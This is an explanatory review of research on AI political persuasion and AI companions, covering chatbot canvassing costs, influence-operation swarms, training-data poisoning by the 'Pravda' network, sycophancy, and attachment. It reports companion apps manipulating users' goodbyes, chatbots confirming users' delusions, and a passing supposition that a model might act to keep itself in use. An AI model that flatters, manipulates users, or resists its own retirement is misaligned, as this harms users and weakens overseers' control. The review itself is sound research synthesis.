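Chen and colleagues began by comparing a chatbot with ordinary campaign material. In their first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented students should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others chatted about the same proposal with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points straight away, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer model did no better than real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

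AI did worse here than it did against champion debaters, perhaps because the conversations were so short. The chatbot typed a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than later models wrote in an average message. It also had instructions to listen and build rapport, which later experiments found less effective than giving people facts.

The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot, and compared the cost with that of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip:

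| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per changed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 |

For the chatbot, the last column is the cost per conversation divided by 0.05, the effect after five weeks. In the first row, advertising accounts for $3.63 of the $3.68, so nearly all the money goes on attracting people's attention and very little on running the chatbot.

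The $100 figure for YouTube depends heavily on the assumption that a real advert would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey, where people watch the video because researchers have told them to. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, YouTube would cost about $7 per changed opinion, far less than the chatbot. Someone who chooses to chat is presumably paying attention, so the chatbot's effect should be reduced by less than the video's. It should probably still be reduced somewhat, since in the transcripts, people who came through Meta engaged less than the paid panel did.

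The $53 figure counts anyone who typed a single statement, and requiring two raises it to about $73. A campaign that held its conversations just before the election, when most of the 13-point effect would remain, could pay as little as $18 per changed opinion. Chen and colleagues call these changes "votes", which overstates the result, since they measured opinions about policies. The table is good evidence that recruiting people makes up most of the cost of AI persuasion, but poor evidence about whether AI is cheaper than advertising.

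### Getting people to start and finish a conversation

Even a campaign with plenty of money would struggle to find enough people. Meta showed the advert with the $1 offer to 8,253 users, which led to 73 conversations in which the person typed at least two statements, a rate of 0.88%. With the measured values, the formula gives 100,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 = 44,000 votes, about a fifth of the total in the hypothetical example, even though the measured effect is more than twice as large. Chen and colleagues similarly calculated 57,000 votes for half of all American adults. They think this may be an upper bound, because people respond better to a university's adverts than to most others. The survey panel is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and yield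 21,000 votes, even if only 1% of the survey effect remained.

Those who do start a conversation may not stay for long. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the latest version of the study with champion debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that their 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce without paying people. Their participants had also chosen to take part, many in several sessions. Voters who would never volunteer for such a study may be harder to persuade, and almost all of the evidence on chatbots leaves them out.

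The researchers also note that digital messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Under the formula, making a chatbot twice as persuasive doubles the number of minds it changes, but raising its reach from 1% to 10% multiplies that number by ten. A campaign with a mediocre chatbot and a large audience might well change more minds than one with an excellent chatbot and a tiny audience.

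Telling people that they are talking to an AI probably doesn't make it much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues' chatbot told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human, and this made no detectable difference to its effect. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves would have other benefits, but it might not do much to reduce persuasion once people are talking to them.

### Why campaigns usually achieve so little

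Field experiments are a useful check on surveys because they measure how real campaigns affect real voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Joshua Kalla (who also co-wrote the chatbot cost study) and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. They found that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own and again found an average effect of zero.

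*Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI and elections, reviews more evidence of this kind. In one trial, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months. The campaign slightly changed who turned out to vote, an effect researchers could detect only because the trial was so large. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. The first trial also suggests that even hundreds of repeated contacts can have little effect.

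One likely reason is the volume of campaign messages. Groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, so any new message competes with a great many others, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A second likely reason is that voters in a general election know each candidate's party, and many settled on a party long ago. Changing someone's view of a tuition policy they have barely considered is easier. Professional canvassers moved opinions on policy by 6.9 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, yet campaign contact in the field has an average effect of zero on votes. The AI's larger effect could shrink in the same way.

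There are exceptions to these averages. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the political organisation Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find persuadable voters, then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. An AI that can hold conversations cheaply could run far more of these experiments than a human team. The campaign would still have to get persuadable voters to talk, and survey voters afterwards to learn which conversations had worked.

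Tiny effects can also matter if the audience is large enough. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers showed about 60 million Facebook users a message that encouraged them to vote and included pictures of friends who said they already had. The researchers estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, or one for every thousand people who saw it, and another 280,000 as its influence spread between friends. The message aimed to raise turnout, which is usually easier than changing people's minds. Facebook also didn't have to recruit an audience, because these people already used the site.

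Rivals would also cancel each other out if they were equally matched, but they may not be. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that social media often rewards content that provokes outrage and fear, and that honest campaigners will not use deception or impersonation to keep up. This concern is reasonable for anonymous social media accounts, but it applies less to a chatbot that openly represents a campaign, because lying could hurt the campaign more than it helped.

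### The argument from distribution and demand

Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of the reach argument before they wrote about the ceiling on persuasion. They argued that generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute, and that distribution is what limits influence operations. After the 2024 US election, they examined the evidence in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

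The magazine WIRED collected 78 cases of people using AI to make political content during elections around the world in 2024. Researchers who examined all 78 found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned version of it to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the researchers estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The robocall that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary used a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it. In a separate count of misinformation about the US election, the News Literacy Project found about seven times as many "cheap fakes", made by methods such as slowing down a video, as AI-generated ones.

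Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. People who seek it out want claims that fit what they already believe and don't examine them closely, so crude fakes are good enough. Everyone else is extremely hard to convince, however good the fake is. Extra misinformation therefore goes mostly to partisans who already consume a lot of it. They say this analysis may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the parties have already met the demand. *Don't Panic Yet* makes much the same case, but allows that AI content could have more effect on subjects where people can find little other information.

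*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the power of deepfakes, which is that social context determines whether content reaches people or resonates with them. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote people rather than attack them, because this reduces their legal and reputational risks.

The review is convincing about deepfakes. Its evidence comes from cases that somebody noticed, so it can't rule out undetected operations, but two other databases that tracked AI content and misinformation in 2024 support the same conclusion. The review is less informative about conversations. A campaign pays for a fake video once and can show it to millions of people, so saving a few hundred dollars on it hardly matters, but the campaign has to produce every conversation separately. At the assumed canvassing wage, AI reduces the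 cost of each conversation from $10 to 5 cents, which would save nearly $100 million over ten million conversations.

The point about demand also looks weaker for conversations, which can persuade people who start out opposed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. However, the researchers had paid them to listen, and the policies were matters of opinion, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about falsehoods that people encounter by choice. The two findings can both be true if people are persuadable in conversations they would rarely choose to have.

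### Chatbots that already have an audience

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy or win attention as an outsider does, so the distribution argument doesn't apply to it. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, none of whom needs an advert to start a conversation. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that millions of people now use chatbots to find out about elections.

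Far fewer people talk to chatbots about politics than the total number of users suggests. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information and 27% trusted it for that purpose. Both figures are old for such a fast-growing technology. Suppose that 7% of 100 million voters get political information from one chatbot, and that a slant in its answers moves them by 2 percentage points. The slant would shift 140,000 people, about three times the result for adverts on Meta, with a smaller effect per person and no recruitment cost.

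The 2-point figure is an assumption and may be high. In most experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people who had agreed to discuss an issue at length. Someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close gives it little chance to change their mind. Users might notice a slant strong enough to matter, and a chatbot is less persuasive to people who believe it is politically biased. They can also switch to a competitor. A company with many customers on both sides of politics has good commercial reasons not to slant its chatbot, though an owner who wanted political power might accept the lost business.

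Distribution therefore remains a serious obstacle for campaigns, foreign governments and anyone else without an audience, but hardly limits the owner of a large chatbot. Outsiders may be trying to reach chatbot users indirectly. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that the articles are meant to be collected by the software that gathers text for training language models. If a model learned false stories from these sites, it could repeat them to users who had never heard of the network. The layout of the sites is good evidence that somebody is trying this, but it doesn't show how often it changes what chatbots tell people.

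### Coordinated personas and influence operations

Outsiders can also use AI agents to join existing online communities. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their style, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. One operator might run thousands of these personas, which could like each other's posts and test different wordings to see which get the best response.

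This would avoid the biggest problem in the chatbot experiments, because nobody would have to agree to a conversation with a campaign. People would read what appears to be a discussion among members of their group. Many people judge what is normal or reasonable partly from what others seem to think, so twenty apparently independent accounts that agree can be persuasive even if none of them argues well. The varied language would also help the accounts evade systems that detect suspiciously similar behaviour.

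Earlier operations with human staff give little reason to expect large effects. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and they think AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that human operators face. But the agency also had trouble distributing its posts widely, and cheaper posts alone would not solve that. Swarms would have to become accepted members of communities that the agency's accounts never reached. Accounts that post fluently over a long period could do this, but Schroeder and colleagues present it as a projection.

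In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from simpler operations in which people use AI to write content or centrally control a set of fake personas. They expect mixed operations to come first, with humans supplying strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while AI provides translation, variety and volume. They describe a state-backed campaign that produced more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This shows that AI can raise output without making the content less believable, but not that more people read it. In experiments, small models that anyone can download have also reduced the time and cost of writing political posts for different personas, but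 nobody has tested them in a real coordinated campaign.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of operations that go further than mass-produced articles. Reportedly, some political campaigns now have AI exchange text messages with voters, and covert operators do the same with the people they target. To judge the effect, researchers would need to know how many people replied, how long they kept texting and what they believed afterwards, which covert operators have no reason to publish.

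The same operation can also reach far more people in some places than in others. The paper by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues concentrates on Mali and Ethiopia. It cites an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and notes that radio is still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed by the polling organisation Afrobarometer. This limits how many people a swarm can reach directly. But radio hosts and other people with an audience read social media, and may mistake a fabricated consensus for public opinion. If a host repeats it on air, listeners may have no sign that it came from fake accounts.

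### One model in many conversations

A campaign's canvassers all push in the same direction on purpose, so replacing them with AI adds only a little correlated influence. The change is larger where people currently get advice from many sources that nobody coordinates. Imagine 10,000 teachers, librarians and well-informed friends, who each answer political questions from 1,000 people. Each has some slant, to the left or to the right, that typically moves listeners by 2 points. The typical size of their average slant (its standard deviation) is

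s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

where s is the typical slant of one adviser, N is the number of advisers, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if their slants are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If the slants are unrelated, they mostly cancel out. With s = 2 and N = 10,000, the average slant is about 0.02 points, which changes about 2,000 of the ten million listeners.

If one model with the same typical slant answers all ten million people, ρ is 1 and the slant doesn't cancel out across conversations. It stays at 2 points however many conversations the model holds, and sways 200,000 people even though each conversation is no more persuasive than before.

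Human advisers are not really independent, since they read the same newspapers and often share a professional culture. If the correlation between their slants (ρ) is only 0.1, their average slant is already about 0.6 points, nearly a third of the single model's. A dominant television channel could produce a higher correlation. AI would therefore strengthen an existing kind of influence, by an amount that depends on how many people rely on the same few models. Using several companies' models would help, but less than it seems if they have all learned from the same text, including text planted to influence them.

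A similar calculation shows why a swarm can mislead people who count opinions. If N people's judgments have a correlation of ρ, together they contain only as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judgments. A thousand commenters with a correlation of 0.1 therefore provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and a thousand accounts repeating one operator's view provide only as much as one. As Schroeder, Cha and colleagues emphasise, groups often judge well because individual mistakes cancel out, but this fails when the mistakes have a common source. A reader who mistakes the thousand accounts for independent people will be far too confident in their apparent agreement.

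Correlation also changes who benefits when everyone has access to the same AI. If two rival campaigns use equally good models, their efforts may cancel out, but a company that supplies both can still decide which positions its models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then move to the suppliers even though the campaigns have equal access. Companies already make such decisions for ordinary users. Late in the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election. That was probably a cautious choice, but it changed a very large number of private conversations at once, which no editor or party leader could have done so quickly.

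A shared slant is at least easier to find than 10,000 separate ones. Anyone can ask a public model the same question about rival candidates a thousand times, compare the answers and publish the results. The company can then correct the slant for every user. This kind of testing works less well if the model treats some groups of users differently, or if the slant appears only in long conversations that outsiders can't see.

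## Long-running relationships with AI companions

A campaign has to find people to talk to its chatbot, and most of the persuasive effect of a single conversation fades within months. Companion AI has neither problem because its users choose to come back, often every day.

The argument that a long-running relationship would give an AI companion unusual influence is roughly this. The system remembers the person, who tells it more and more. Its advice proves useful, so the person comes to trust it. They grow attached to it, then begin to fear losing it, and they talk less with friends who might disagree with it. If the system's owner then has it promote a political view, the person hears that view from something they trust, with few people around to contradict it.

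### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary widely because surveys define companionship differently. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. According to iDNES.cz's *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace*, that category includes people who ask a chatbot for entertainment or relationship advice. The centre's director, Lee Rainie, told the Hindustan Times in *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?* that only about 8% of the broader population call the AI a friend. Between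 4% and 8% of American adults would be roughly 10 to 20 million people.

Young people are more likely to use AI companions. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Common Sense Media, an American charity, reports that over 70% of US teenagers have used AI companions and about half use them regularly (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support*, 2026).

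People who use AI for companionship mostly use general-purpose chatbots. Only 3% of US adults, and 7% of those under 30, use Character.ai, one of the best-known companion services (McClain 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). In a UK sample, a third of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, though only 4% did so daily. The companies best placed to persuade people through these relationships are therefore probably the large chatbot companies, whose products people already use for other purposes.

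### Memory, disclosure and trust

A chatbot's memory of its user seems to matter less than one would expect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, by about 0.15 points on the researchers' scale, and the increase was the same in all three groups.

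Two longer trials also suggest that a chatbot can get much of the benefit of knowing someone by acting as if it does. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot over three weeks, even though the researchers wiped its chat history after every conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a chatbot access to past conversations had mostly null effects over four weeks, although people clearly noticed the difference. Warm, sociable versions of the chatbot seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot lacked that access.

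In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the version of the AI that remembered them, and they later accepted slightly more of its suggestions in a test about unusual uses for a household object. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they could easily be due to chance. The trial also covered only a few days of memory, and nobody has run one with the years of messages that a long-term user might build up.

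The evidence on self-disclosure is firmer. Kirk and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt sharing personal information, and the average was 68 out of 100 whichever version they used. Comfort was higher among people assigned to discuss emotional subjects than among those assigned to discuss politics, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. In the Elon survey, 39% of the people who used AI socially or emotionally said they sometimes told it things they didn't tell other people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*. These disclosures give the system's owner a detailed record of people's worries. It is less clear how much that record would help with persuasion, because personalisation added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions.

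Trust also grows with use. Akbulut and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over the five days, and became more willing to take its advice. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so some of the change could reflect people getting used to the task. In Kirk and colleagues' longer trial, ratings of helpfulness stayed flat in most groups and fell when the conversations were emotional. People also don't accept everything an AI tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

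### Attachment and the fear of losing it

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial of attachment. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that can be added or subtracted to change the model's behaviour. Adding it made the model tell jokes, express feelings and show interest in the user as a person, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to models steered to different degrees, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

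The warm versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points. Sadness grew over the month for every version, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation.

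Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" becoming separate from "liking", as it does in some addictions. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over the month, these people liked the AI less but felt sadder at parting from it. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about a quarter of participants would fall into that group even if both measures rose or fell at random. Comparing versions of the AI gives better evidence. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and warm conversations about emotional subjects produced one for every 11, compared with cold conversations about politics.

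Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that peak. The researchers suggest that companies reach it by training models on people's reactions to short conversations, in which warmth is most appealing.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI that is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people dependent. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

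But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so those who were already becoming lonely may have chosen to talk more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The results for what the researchers did randomise are less worrying. At the same level of use, both voices led to less dependence than text, and personal conversations led to less dependence than open-ended ones. The result for personal conversations is hard to reconcile with Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI by almost 9 points. But the two teams used different questions, and Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance includes acting on the AI's advice, which people are more likely to do when the conversation is about their own lives.

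People can form relationships with chatbots that weren't designed for them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. Because they were already companion users, the result may have more to do with them than with chatbots.

### Appeals to stay, and the protests over GPT-4o

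Some companion apps appear to exploit attachment deliberately. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation. These apps made users feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or described physically holding on to them. Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School led the audit, which also included experiments with members of the general public. In those experiments, the manipulative messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

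That multiple starts from a very low base, since most people who say goodbye then leave. De Freitas and colleagues traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found that the more obviously manipulative tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company could lose a customer for a few extra minutes of use. These tactics also look like a fairly weak way to influence beliefs, because people who feel manipulated are probably less ready to believe what they hear next.

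Attachment that users form without such tricks may be more powerful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many ChatGPT users protested that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Some wanted it back for their work, but others said they had lost a friend or partner. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model the following month, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Users organised petitions and filled the live chat of a podcast on which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a guest, but the company still retired the model.

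*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research on users of Replika, a popular companion app, who reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed the service. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, describes users of another, especially warm model who felt that their companions were "being taken from them" (quoted in Lacy, *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy?*, 2026).

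The GPT-4o protests are the clearest case so far of attachment to an AI leading people to act together. There is no good evidence that the model organised them, and OpenAI didn't want them. But a small minority of users made a large company reverse a product decision, at least temporarily. If a company or regulator needs to withdraw a dangerous model, the people most attached to it may resist, and a model that acted to keep itself in use would already have their support. An owner would find it harder to turn this loyalty to a political cause, since the GPT-4o users were defending something they already loved and didn't need to be persuaded.

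### Flattery and the loss of other opinions

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, flattering users by agreeing with them, which can make them pleasant company. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, a change caused partly by training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that after talking to a sycophantic AI, people in a dispute were more convinced that they were right, by about 1.1 points on the researchers' rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about 0.5 points. Worryingly, they also trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again.

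The longer trial found less effect on confidence. For three weeks, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one, which argued back. The flattering AI left people more certain of their views than the challenging AI did, but not detectably more certain than the neutral one did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI also didn't increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. Some of the effect that researchers attribute to flattery may therefore come from comparing it with an AI that disagrees.

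In the trial, the flattering AI changed whom people wanted to confide in, but over three weeks it did not reduce the time they spent with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar shift after only five days. People became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except when the chatbot worked from a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that using stored facts made the chatbot seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person.

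People who keep their conversations with an AI companion secret can't easily ask anyone else whether its advice is good, even if they see other people as often as before. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026), a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, found that 15% of those in a relationship regularly talked to an AI that simulated a romantic partner. More than half of these users hid at least some of this from their real partner.

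Real conversations offer more direct evidence of whether people hand over their judgement. In January 2026, Anthropic published an analysis that used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude for cases in which the AI might seriously distort a user's beliefs, replace their values or take over their decisions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because Claude confirmed a speculative theory. About 1 in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, for instance by telling them who in their life was behaving badly. About 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. In some of these, users asked Claude to write complete messages to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

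These rates are low, but popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean nearly 17,000 cases in every 100 million. The researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, so they measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, which suggests that they were often asking for this kind of help. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of American chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. These figures reflect how users judge themselves more than any measured effect, but they make it hard to argue that only a few troubled people are affected.

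### Delusions

The most serious reports concern people who develop delusions that a chatbot appears to confirm. The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe he had discovered an enormously important mathematical formula. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after describing it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

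This case includes most of the steps in the argument. Brooks had long conversations with a system he trusted, it agreed with him, and he heard little disagreement from experts. One independent opinion did a great deal to end his delusion, which shows how fragile such beliefs can be. Other people have fared worse, and by November 2025 the newspaper had found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospital admissions and three deaths.

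Nobody knows how common such cases are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, which would have been about 560,000 people. But the World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people have schizophrenia, a share more than four times as high. Many of the people in OpenAI's figure would probably have had these symptoms without a chatbot. The figure doesn't show how often a chatbot caused a delusion, made one worse or persuaded somebody to see a doctor. To find out, researchers would need people's medical records from before they began using chatbots, as well as their conversations.

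The delusions are ambiguous evidence about persuasion. They show that some people will change their lives, against their own interests, because of what a chatbot tells them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be unusually good at this kind of persuasion. But in the reported cases the chatbot mostly seems to have amplified ideas that the users brought up or welcomed, and no one set out to instil a particular belief.

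### Benefits, null results and who chooses a companion

Many users say companions help them. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in the Elon survey, 59% of people who used AI for social and emotional purposes said it gave them the support they needed, and about half said talking to it made them feel better when they were stressed. Most still preferred talking to friends or family. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a group of users whom researchers call "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely but score higher on problematic use. For someone with nobody else to talk to, being less lonely may be worth the more problematic use.

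The trials have found neither large benefits nor large harms. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions of the AI improved people's mood straight after a conversation but made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression or general wellbeing over the month.

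These trials paid members of the public to talk to an AI they hadn't chosen. People who seek out companions differ from these participants. Gault reports that Gallup found young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but could not tell whether loneliness had led them to it. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who had used companion chatbots before, which could mean that companions make people dependent or that dependent people like companions.

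Selection makes companions look more harmful in the surveys than they are, because some of these people would have been lonely anyway. It could also make the trials look too reassuring. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people with a stronger desire for company saw the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported a larger influence on their relationships. The average effect in the general population could be zero even if the effect on the few per cent who most want a companion is considerable. This group might be too small to swing most elections, but large enough to matter for fraud or extremist recruitment.

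### Whether a relationship makes people adopt a promoted view

People get attached to chatbots, but this doesn't show that chatbots can change what they believe. Relationships might increase how much people use a system, how much they trust it, or how readily they adopt a view that its owner wants to promote. Companions would be a powerful tool of persuasion only if relationships had the third effect.

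Direct tests of the effect on use have had mixed results. Warmth, flattery and emotional goodbyes make people want to continue, but much of the evidence is about what people say they intend to do. In the one comparison of later habits, people used Replika less than word games. In direct tests of trust, flattery increases trust within a single conversation, but the evidence that trust keeps growing over weeks is weaker.

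No study appears to have directly tested whether people adopt a view that their long-term AI companion promotes. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI promoted a position to strangers in one sitting, and Carrillo and colleagues' weekly conversations had no fixed position to promote. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions should be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they know their users intimately and the users are attached to them. This is sensible but remains a conjecture. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites earlier evidence that building rapport makes a chatbot more trusted and influential, though a friendly introduction is very different from a year of confiding in a companion.

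The nearest evidence concerns a belief that nobody set out to promote, that AI is really conscious. After a month with the warm versions of the AI in Kirk and colleagues' study, people agreed with this more than people who used the cold versions did, by about 5 points out of 100. Among people who had only one conversation, there was no detectable difference. This might mean that a relationship changes beliefs in a way that one conversation can't. However, the single-conversation group answered a month later and had plenty of time to forget, whereas the others had been talking to the AI until the end. The warm versions also claimed to have feelings and experiences, which is a kind of argument that AI is conscious, but a companion's friendliness gives people no similar reason to support a policy such as a tax cut.

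The features that build a relationship can also conflict with those that persuade. People like a flattering AI because it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. A companion that began to argue for its owner's politics would have to disagree with many of its users, and would lose some of what had made them trust it. It could have more success with people who had no opinion on a subject, or by encouraging users in the views that suited its owner and staying quiet about the rest. This would be harder to notice, and no experiment so far has ruled it out.

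A proper test would need four groups. Over several weeks, some people would talk to a warm AI and others to a plain one, and in each case the AI would promote a position to half of them and never mention it to the rest. The relationship's contribution would be

(warm promoting − warm silent) − (plain promoting − plain silent).

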